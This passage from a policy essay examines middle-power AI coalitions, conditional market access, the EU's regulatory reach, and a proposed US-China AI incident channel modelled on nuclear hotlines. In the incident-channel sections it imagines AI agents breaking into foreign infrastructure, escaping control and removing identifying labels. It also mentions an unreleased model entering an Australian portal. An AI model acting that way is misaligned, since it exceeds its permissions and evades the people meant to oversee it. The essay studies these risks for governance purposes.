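A vote that same week showed how hard this may be. Russia proposed a resolution affirming the UN's role in discussing civilian AI and supporting its scientific panel and Global Dialogue. A General Assembly committee approved it 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, as EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports. China, India and Brazil supported it, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). The full Assembly was due to vote on it in December.

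Norway voted against the resolution two months after asking for a UN institution. The two positions may have been consistent. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural, and the European Union complained that the text was an attempt to influence a separate UN process before governments had properly discussed it. The United States objected instead that the draft favoured particular technologies. Many allies therefore sided with Washington, but apparently for their own reasons. A UN institution would still need support from many of the 79 governments that voted for the resolution, and they may not want the one Norway and Finland have in mind.

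Their next big opportunity is the Global Dialogue's second session in New York in May 2027. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) notes that the session will coincide with a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement that led to the Dialogue.

### The case for middle powers acting together

In January 2026 the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that the old international order was not coming back. He argued that a middle power negotiating alone with a great power is in a weak position, because it has to accept what it is offered and compete with others to be the most accommodating. On AI, he said Canada was working with other democracies so they would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers". Hyperscalers are the companies that run the largest data centres.

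LaForge and Orr have proposed that middle powers make entry to their combined markets depend on testing and audit. Canada alone could not do much to a company like OpenAI by closing its own market, but the company would lose much more by refusing if the European Union, Australia and others set the same condition.

If a coalition adopted such a rule, a developer would submit a new model to any member's AI security institute. The institute would run the agreed tests, and the other members would accept the results. Auditors would check whether the developer had fixed the problems the tests found and kept proper records of incidents. A developer that refused could not sell the model to companies or governments in any member country. Some people would still reach it through foreign connections, but banks and hospitals would be unlikely to break the law to use it.

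This form of conditional market access applies to companies, so a member only has to decide whether one product has passed its tests. It avoids the risk in Trager and colleagues' certification scheme that auditors would have to call US oversight inadequate.

Campaigners have asked for something similar. After the September call, Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, urged every country to exclude companies that could not meet basic safety requirements. Aguirre leads the Future of Life Institute, which also wants licensing, criminal liability for executives and a halt to the most dangerous work. A coalition could make market access depend on safety without accepting the institute's other demands.

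### How much business a coalition could put at stake

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish full accounts of their sales by country, but Google's parent company does. Alphabet earned 49% of its revenue in the United States in 2024 and 51% elsewhere. As a rough estimate, assume that AI companies have the same split, and that their foreign sales follow the size of each economy. China can be left out because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services there. The remaining foreign economies produced about $63 trillion in 2024, so:

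share of revenue at stake = 51% × coalition's GDP ÷ $63 trillion

| Coalition | Approximate GDP | Share of revenue at stake |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 countries in the September call | $17 trillion | 14% |
| Those countries and the rest of the EU | $27 trillion | 22% |
| The same group with Britain and Japan | $35 trillion | 28% |

The true shares could be higher, because rich countries probably spend more of their income on AI than poor ones do. They could be lower if AI companies rely more than Google does on American business customers. The companies' users seem to be spread more widely across countries than their revenue. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that the United States accounted for about 22% of Claude's use.

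These shares are large enough to make a company accept testing, but perhaps not to make it slow down. A company with annual sales of $50 billion, 22% of them in the coalition, would lose $11 billion a year by leaving. If it had to wait three months before selling each year's new model there, it would risk at most a quarter of those sales, or $2.75 billion. The actual loss would be smaller because customers could keep using the previous model. If the coalition demanded a three-month delay everywhere, the company would risk up to $12.5 billion and might prefer to leave.

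Companies facing such pressure have warned that they might leave, suspended service, or changed their products. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, but two days later he said it had no plans to leave. Earlier that spring, Italy's data protection authority had ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding an age check and a way for Europeans to object to the use of their data in training. Italy produces only about 2% of the world's output, but the changes it wanted cost OpenAI little.

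Other companies have withheld products. Meta said in July 2024 that it would not release in the EU its next AI models that could handle images, blaming unpredictable regulation. After Canada passed a law in 2023 to make large platforms pay news publishers, Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram there, while Google agreed to pay. News mattered more to Google's search engine than to Meta's social networks. An AI company would likewise weigh the condition against the value of the customers it would lose, and might delay its best model to turn those customers against the rule.

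### The landmine treaty

Middle powers have made an important agreement without the largest military powers before. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in just over a year to sign a ban on antipersonnel landmines. Supporters negotiated outside the UN's disarmament conference, where any member could block a decision. At the final talks in Oslo, the United States asked for exceptions, including one for mines in Korea. The others refused, and 122 countries, including most of Washington's NATO allies, signed in December 1997 without the United States, Russia or China.

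The mine ban treaty has had its greatest effect on its members, which have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines and cleared large areas of land. Recorded casualties from mines and similar explosives fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013, though newer wars have since pushed them up.

The treaty's effect on states that did not join is harder to identify. Legal trade in the mines nearly ended, partly because so many former buyers had joined. The United States had stopped exporting them in 1992, before the treaty existed. Barack Obama limited their use to Korea in 2014, Donald Trump removed that limit in 2020, and Joe Biden restored it in 2022 but sent mines to Ukraine in 2024. The stigma may have influenced some American presidents, but it did not prevent their successors from changing the policy. Russia has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine since its full-scale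 invasion in 2022.

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the mine ban treaty between December 2025 and February 2026 because they thought they might need mines against a Russian attack. Their withdrawal suggests that governments may abandon a rule that binds them but not a dangerous rival. Finland, Estonia and Latvia backed the AI call later in 2026.

A coalition on AI would also achieve less by restraining its own members. Many members of the landmine treaty had mines to destroy or minefields to clear, so they could save lives whatever Washington did. Most countries in the September call have no frontier developer to restrain, so they need to change what foreign companies do. The European Union has more experience of that.

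### How EU rules spread

The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the spread of European rules through trade the *Brussels effect*. It happens when a company wants to stay in the European market and finds one worldwide version of a product cheaper than two. In 2022, the EU required new phones to use a common charging port, USB-C. Apple switched its new iPhones to USB-C worldwide in 2023, because making a separate European phone would have been expensive.

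The effect is weaker when companies can cheaply treat Europeans differently. Another EU law forced Apple to allow rival app stores on iPhones, and in March 2024 Apple did so only in the EU. When the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, Microsoft extended the law's main privacy rights to customers worldwide. But Facebook moved the legal agreements of about 1.5 billion users outside Europe and North America from Ireland to the United States, where the European law would not protect them.

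AI has features of both cases. A developer trains a large model once and sells it in many countries, so if European testers find that it helps people make weapons, fixing the model protects everyone. But the developer could instead add a filter for European users only, or release the model everywhere else first. A coalition that wants its rules to spread should therefore concentrate on training, security and the model itself, which are harder to vary by country.

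The EU has already begun to apply such rules. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual sales, or $1.5 billion for the company in the earlier example. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a voluntary code that explains how to comply. Meta refused to sign but is still subject to the Act.

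AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, thinks governments should enforce laws like these before seeking a new institution. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a worldwide agreement would take years, while fines in the billions or prison sentences for executives would quickly end reckless behaviour. He is right that enforcement is faster, at least where the law is clear, which it was not in the Australian case.

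EU rules have also changed some governments' conduct. The EU lets companies send personal data freely to countries whose protection it considers adequate, and Japan added safeguards for European data to qualify in 2019. European judges struck down two data-transfer arrangements with the United States, partly because of American surveillance. In 2022 Biden restricted that surveillance and created a court to hear foreigners' complaints, which led to a third arrangement. The EU won protection for the data it controlled but did not persuade the United States to adopt its whole approach, and Congress has still not passed a general privacy law.

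### Objections to a coalition without Washington

Middle powers depend on American models and chips, so they could be cut off. In June 2026 the European AI Forum, an industry group, responded to the American block on foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Its *No surprise, no wake-up call* (2026) warned that Europe relied on American providers and hoped for the best. A coalition's threat to refuse a model loses some of its force if Washington can withhold that model for its own reasons.

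One proposal is for middle powers to build frontier models together. A memo from Uppsala University (2026) argues that adopting foreign AI leaves them dependent, while avoiding it could leave them far behind economically and militarily. It argues that they could escape both outcomes by pooling computing power, energy, researchers and data. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) makes the same case and notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

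That figure includes people who have moved to American companies and might not want to come back. The *Blueprint* accepts that these countries probably need much more investment to keep up with the frontier. The European projects announced in Paris in December are far too small for that. A shared laboratory could give the coalition a fallback in several years, but it cannot replace American models now. It would also add another developer to the race, unless the coalition's members accepted the same limits they wanted for other developers.

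In the meantime, the United States and coalition members depend on each other. American AI companies want foreign customers, and makers of advanced chips need machines from ASML, a Dutch company. Members could also turn to Chinese models, but a coalition could hardly exempt them from its tests. Anyone can download some of these models, so members would have to apply the testing requirement to the companies that sell services based on them.

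The members also want different things. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates want American chips, German companies worry about the cost of regulation, and Kenya and South Africa have good reason to care more about access. A narrow rule would be easier to agree on than a common policy on AI. For example, all members could require developers to report serious accidents while disagreeing about copyright or military AI. The coalition could also give poorer members free use of its testers, as the September call suggests, so that they benefit immediately.

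A market rule may also miss the most dangerous systems, because a government can only refuse products that are offered for sale. OpenAI had not released the model that entered the Australian portal. A coalition could set conditions for the company as well as the product. To sell any model, a developer would have to report accidents involving all its models, including unreleased ones, and let inspectors examine how it contained those models. Drug regulators do something similar when they inspect foreign factories before allowing imports.

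But a developer might hide an internal project from inspectors, which is harder to do with a factory's production line. The whistleblower channels promised in Paris would help expose such projects, and a company caught lying could lose its whole market in the coalition. Washington could still forbid its companies to admit foreign inspectors, so reporting is a more realistic condition than inspection, though it is easier to cheat on.

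American retaliation may be the hardest problem. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over a tax on digital services that would fall mainly on American companies. Carney's government dropped the tax two days later, before the first payments were due. Seven months later, in Davos, Carney urged middle powers to act together. His experience supports his argument, but it also shows how quickly a coalition member might give in.

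A large coalition can also give in to pressure. In 2012 the European Union began charging foreign airlines for the carbon emissions of their flights to and from Europe. China forbade its airlines to take part, and Congress passed a law allowing the US government to do the same. The EU then suspended the charge for flights between Europe and other continents, even though it had 27 member states and a very large market.

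A coalition would stand a better chance if its members agreed in advance to respond together when Washington punished one of them. The EU has had a law for this purpose since December 2023. It lets the EU restrict trade, investment and public contracts in response to economic pressure, but the EU did not use it against American tariffs in 2025. Members would also have to share the cost, because the same tariff would hurt Canada, which sells most of its exports to the United States, far more than Norway.

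## Agreement between the United States and China

A coalition of middle powers can set conditions for the models its members buy, but it cannot stop the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, from racing each other. To stop the race, the two countries would have to make promises to each other. They have made a few since 2023, nearly all short and general.

### The talks so far

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva the following May. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions, and they issued no joint statement. In Lima in November 2024, the two presidents affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government had to give up much, because neither was known to want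 a computer to make that decision.

Donald Trump discussed AI with Xi in Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry then confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI, as the South China Morning Post (2026) reported. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. US-based specialists were more doubtful, and DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* called the promise of the new channels uncertain.

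US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first round of the AI dialogue in September, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) in Taiwan's United Daily News. Days later, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments announced that the dialogue would continue in November. They also agreed to set up an *incident channel*, a line for warning each other of serious AI accidents or misuse.

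Bessent described broader aims in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, days after Washington restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced chips. The two leaders expect to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

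Bessent and He are also their countries' chief trade negotiators, and United Daily News reported that officials were preparing the AI talks as part of the trade talks. This arrangement gives AI regular attention from people close to both presidents. But the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and a new tariff dispute could interrupt the AI talks too.

### What is in writing

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes two nearly identical texts of the September agreement, one from the White House and one from the Chinese government. The main difference is that the White House writes "super intelligence" where the Chinese government writes "AI". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording but kept its own.

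The understanding on military decisions is much less certain. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in them. VOA found no mention of this in any written statement released after the talks. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that, in China's published account, Xi called for AI to remain under human control. But he had said much the same in Washington in September, and the phrase does not necessarily refer to weapons.

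| Subject | Who has described it | Written record |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, 2024 | Both governments | Each government's account of the meeting |
| AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Both governments | Two nearly identical texts |
| Humans involved in military decisions, November 2026 | Bessent, on television | None |
| AI always under human control | Xi | Chinese accounts, in general terms |
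| "Joint guardrails" on AI, November 2026 | Trump, to reporters | None |

Bessent also gave two versions of the promise. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first refers to "any military decisions" and then says that a person must be involved before either side launches a "major military operation". Some warships have guns that shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would react too slowly. The first version might forbid automatic firing, while the second would allow it.

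Neither version specifies how much the person must do. An officer who approves 200 targets an hour on a computer's recommendation is involved, but has 18 seconds to consider each one. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make.

Compliance would be hard to check even if the text were precise, because an outsider who sees a missile launch cannot tell whether a person or an AI ordered it. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. The understanding may still help officers in both armed forces who want to keep people in charge, but neither government could safely rely on it when planning for war.

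Trump's "joint guardrails" are even vaguer. Before the September summit he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), so his announcement on 20 November was a change of tone. But KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. HuffPost Greece reported that when NBC asked Trump what he meant by guardrails on a minimal basis, he said he and Xi had not gone into definitions.

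### How an incident channel would run

The incident channel does not seem to be working yet. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that the details still had to be settled. The governments had set the next round of their dialogue for 27 November, but they do not seem to have announced that the channel has opened.

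Older agreements on nuclear accidents suggest how an AI agreement between the United States and China could work. If an American company were testing an AI agent and it broke into the computers of a Chinese port, Chinese engineers would see an attack from the United States but not know who was behind it.

1. **An event on an agreed list triggers a warning.** A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union required each to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and risk war. An AI list could include any agent that enters essential infrastructure abroad without permission.
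2. **The company tells its own government.** The company is likely to know first, so the channel depends on a domestic law that makes it report within hours.
3. **A duty officer sends the message.** Each government needs an office that is open day and night and has authority to send a warning without waiting for a minister. The US State Department has run such an office for nuclear messages to Moscow since 1988.
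4. **The message follows a fixed form.** It gives the time of the break-in, the network addresses the agent used, what it did, and whether the company has stopped it. It also states that the US government did not order the intrusion. It does not need to include the model's weights or explain how the company trained it.
5. **The other side checks what it can.** Chinese engineers search the port's records for the same addresses. If the agent is still active an hour after the Americans said it had stopped, the message was wrong.
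6. **The two offices stay in touch.** They send corrections, put technical staff in contact if both agree, and confirm when the incident is over.

The fifth step has a serious limit, because China can check what happened on its own network but not whether the intrusion was an accident. A government could attack on purpose and then apologize for it as an accident.

A warning can still be useful evidence even if some warnings are false. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 intrusions by American AI agents, 900 are accidents and 100 are deliberate. The United States sends a warning after 90% of the accidents, and also after 30% of the deliberate intrusions to pass them off as accidents. China then receives 810 honest warnings and 30 false ones. A warning therefore lowers the chance that an intrusion was deliberate from 10% to about 4% (30 ÷ 840).

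If China receives no warning, the intrusion is one of 90 accidents or 70 attacks, and the chance that it was deliberate rises to 70 ÷ 160, or about 44%. A reliable channel therefore makes silence look more hostile, which is dangerous if the company is silent because it hasn't noticed the intrusion, as happened for weeks in the Australian case. Governments that open such a channel should also require their developers to monitor their agents, and tell each other how often that monitoring is likely to fail.

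The channel would also miss anything a government wanted to hide. Neither country would report an AI system that its own intelligence service was using to break into the other's networks. Each might also hesitate to describe a flaw before its companies had fixed it, because the other country could exploit it.

### Hotlines, ships and the year 2000

Commentators have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, messages between the American and Soviet leaders took hours to arrive. The two countries agreed to set up a hotline the following June. It used teleprinters rather than telephones, and operators tested it every hour. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft flying towards the area were going to help the ship. Soviet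 commanders could see the aircraft but not their purpose, and an AI channel is meant for similar situations.

Unlike the hotline, which only carried messages between leaders, the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea set rules for behaviour. American and Soviet ships had collided several times while harassing each other, so the two governments banned mock attacks, such as aiming guns at the other side's ships, and agreed on signals to show what a ship was about to do. Naval officers met every year to review complaints. Incidents became less frequent but did not stop, and in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea.

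The sea agreement worked partly because each captain could see whether the other was obeying it. A similar rule for AI might require developers to label their agents' traffic during tests, so that a port's engineers could identify a stray agent at once. But a misbehaving agent might be able to remove its label more easily than a warship can hide its flag.

The joint US-Russian centre for the year-2000 computer problem allowed more checking. Many older computers stored years as two digits, and officials feared that at midnight on 31 December 1999 a faulty Russian warning system might report an American missile attack. Russian officers therefore sat beside Americans at a base in Colorado for about three weeks and watched data from American sensors. If a screen in Moscow had shown an attack, they could have told Moscow immediately that the American screens were clear. Russia had stopped planning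 for the centre during the Kosovo war earlier in 1999, but resumed in September because the deadline was fixed. In 2000 the two countries agreed to open a permanent centre in Moscow, but never opened it.

A joint AI centre could let Chinese and American analysts compare records of an intrusion. It would be the best of the three models for telling an accident from an attack, but the hardest to agree on, because each side would learn what the other's defences could detect. AI also has no fixed deadline to force a decision, as the Y2K bug did on 1 January 2000.

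The United States and China have a poor record with such arrangements. Their defence ministries have had a telephone link since 2008, but in February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his US counterpart. The two armed forces have discussed safety at sea under a 1998 agreement, but the meetings stopped in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*.

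*Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) recommends regular communication between the two governments. Frequent tests of an AI channel, like those of the 1963 hotline, would help to build that habit. The mood between the governments is fairly good at present. A military working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November (Global Times, *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai*, 2026), and in September the governments agreed to sign a memorandum on the subject (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). An AI channel would be more useful if both sides promised to keep it open during political disputes, when they would be most likely to mistake an accident for an attack.

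### China's own coalition

China is also gathering partners while it talks to Washington. In October 2023 Xi launched a Global AI Governance Initiative, which calls for equal rights to develop AI and opposes exclusive groups that hold other countries back. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build their AI skills and infrastructure. More than 140 countries sponsored it, and the United States supported it.

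A year later, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, which would probably also host its headquarters. He warned that AI could end up limited to a few countries and companies. At the July 2026 conference, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the developing world, according to Asia Times (2026). China's offer includes training, infrastructure and models that anyone can download, which appeals to governments that could not afford a large American package or might not get permission to buy one.

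China's complaint about exclusive groups has some merit. Nobody has invited it into the network of AI security institutes, though it is one of the two countries whose models most need testing, and the American-led Pax Silica grouping exists partly to compete with it. But Beijing also uses its control of supplies against other countries. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, metals needed for many electronic products, and the restrictions affected American allies as well as the United States.

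The proposed organisation would focus on access and development, so it could bring in governments that see little benefit in safety rules alone. But a body based in Shanghai would probably find it as awkward to criticise Chinese developers as an American-led one would to criticise OpenAI. If each power gathers its own partners, countries may also have to choose between two sets of rules.

### Whom to settle with first

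Supporters of a US-China bargain want the two countries to agree before any others are involved, as in the draft treaty to halt superintelligence. They can cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which most countries joined after the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a draft.

US allies would benefit from a safer race without having to choose between their protector and a major trading partner. But they would have little influence over the terms. West Germany's chancellor, Kurt Kiesinger, complained in 1967 of "atomic complicity" between the superpowers. Allies could also worry that an AI deal would involve concessions on other issues. At the Shenzhen meeting Trump told Xi that the United States did not support Taiwanese independence, according to Chinese state media. This is a long-standing American position and does not prove that the two sides made a trade, but Taiwan has a lot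 to lose if Washington ever bargains over AI and the island's future together.

An ally that feels bypassed may hurry to make its own deal. In July 1971, Japan learned of Richard Nixon's planned visit to Beijing only minutes before he announced it. Japan established diplomatic relations with China the following year, more than six years before the United States did.

Others want Washington to unite its allies first and then negotiate from strength. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that democracies secure the chip supply chain, build a clear lead and offer to share the benefits with countries that supported them. Bessent made a related argument in November, calling the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

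NATO's decision of December 1979 is a good precedent for this view. The allies agreed to station 572 new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe while offering to negotiate over the Soviet missiles aimed at them. The Soviet Union walked out of the talks in November 1983, when the new missiles began to arrive, but in 1987 it signed a treaty that eliminated both sides' weapons of this type. Washington consulted its allies throughout, and they got what they had asked for, but they faced huge protests and the process took eight years. Historians disagree about how much of the result was due to the missiles and how much to Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985.

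Eight years is a very long time in AI. Under this approach, the allies would lose sales to China and probably face Chinese retaliation long before they knew whether a bargain would follow. China might also respond to the coalition by trying to develop AI faster.

A third group argues that countries left out of a bargain between two powers would reject it. Climate diplomacy partly supports this view. At the Copenhagen conference in December 2009, the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa wrote the final accord among themselves. Several smaller countries objected, and the conference only "took note" of it. In November 2014, Barack Obama and Xi announced national climate targets together, a year before nearly 200 parties adopted an agreement at the Paris conference. The two powers moved first both times, but in 2014 they set targets only for themselves and left other countries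 a year to negotiate the rest.

| Who settles first | What US allies could gain | What they could lose |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and China | An earlier end to the race, less pressure to take sides | A say in the terms, and interests that Washington might trade away |
| The United States and its allies | A share in writing the demands, a stronger joint position | Sales to China, and years of waiting |
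| A wide group of countries | A vote, and rights for countries that only bear the risk | Speed, and perhaps the participation of both leading powers |

If other countries refused to cooperate, the effect would depend on what the agreement covered. The United States and China can warn each other about AI agents that escape control on their own initiative, without help from other governments. But they could not track new chips without the governments that host the hardware makers, so those governments could demand a role in writing such an agreement. Kenya has no comparable leverage, though its citizens would be exposed to the same accidents.

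It therefore makes sense for Washington and Beijing to start the incident channel between themselves, as long as other countries can join later. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments took only five months to adopt a convention requiring a state to notify any country that a nuclear accident might affect. No such duty exists for AI. If the channel were working next year and an OpenAI agent entered a Chinese government server, Beijing could expect a warning. Australia, an American ally, would still have no such assurance if an agent entered one of its servers.
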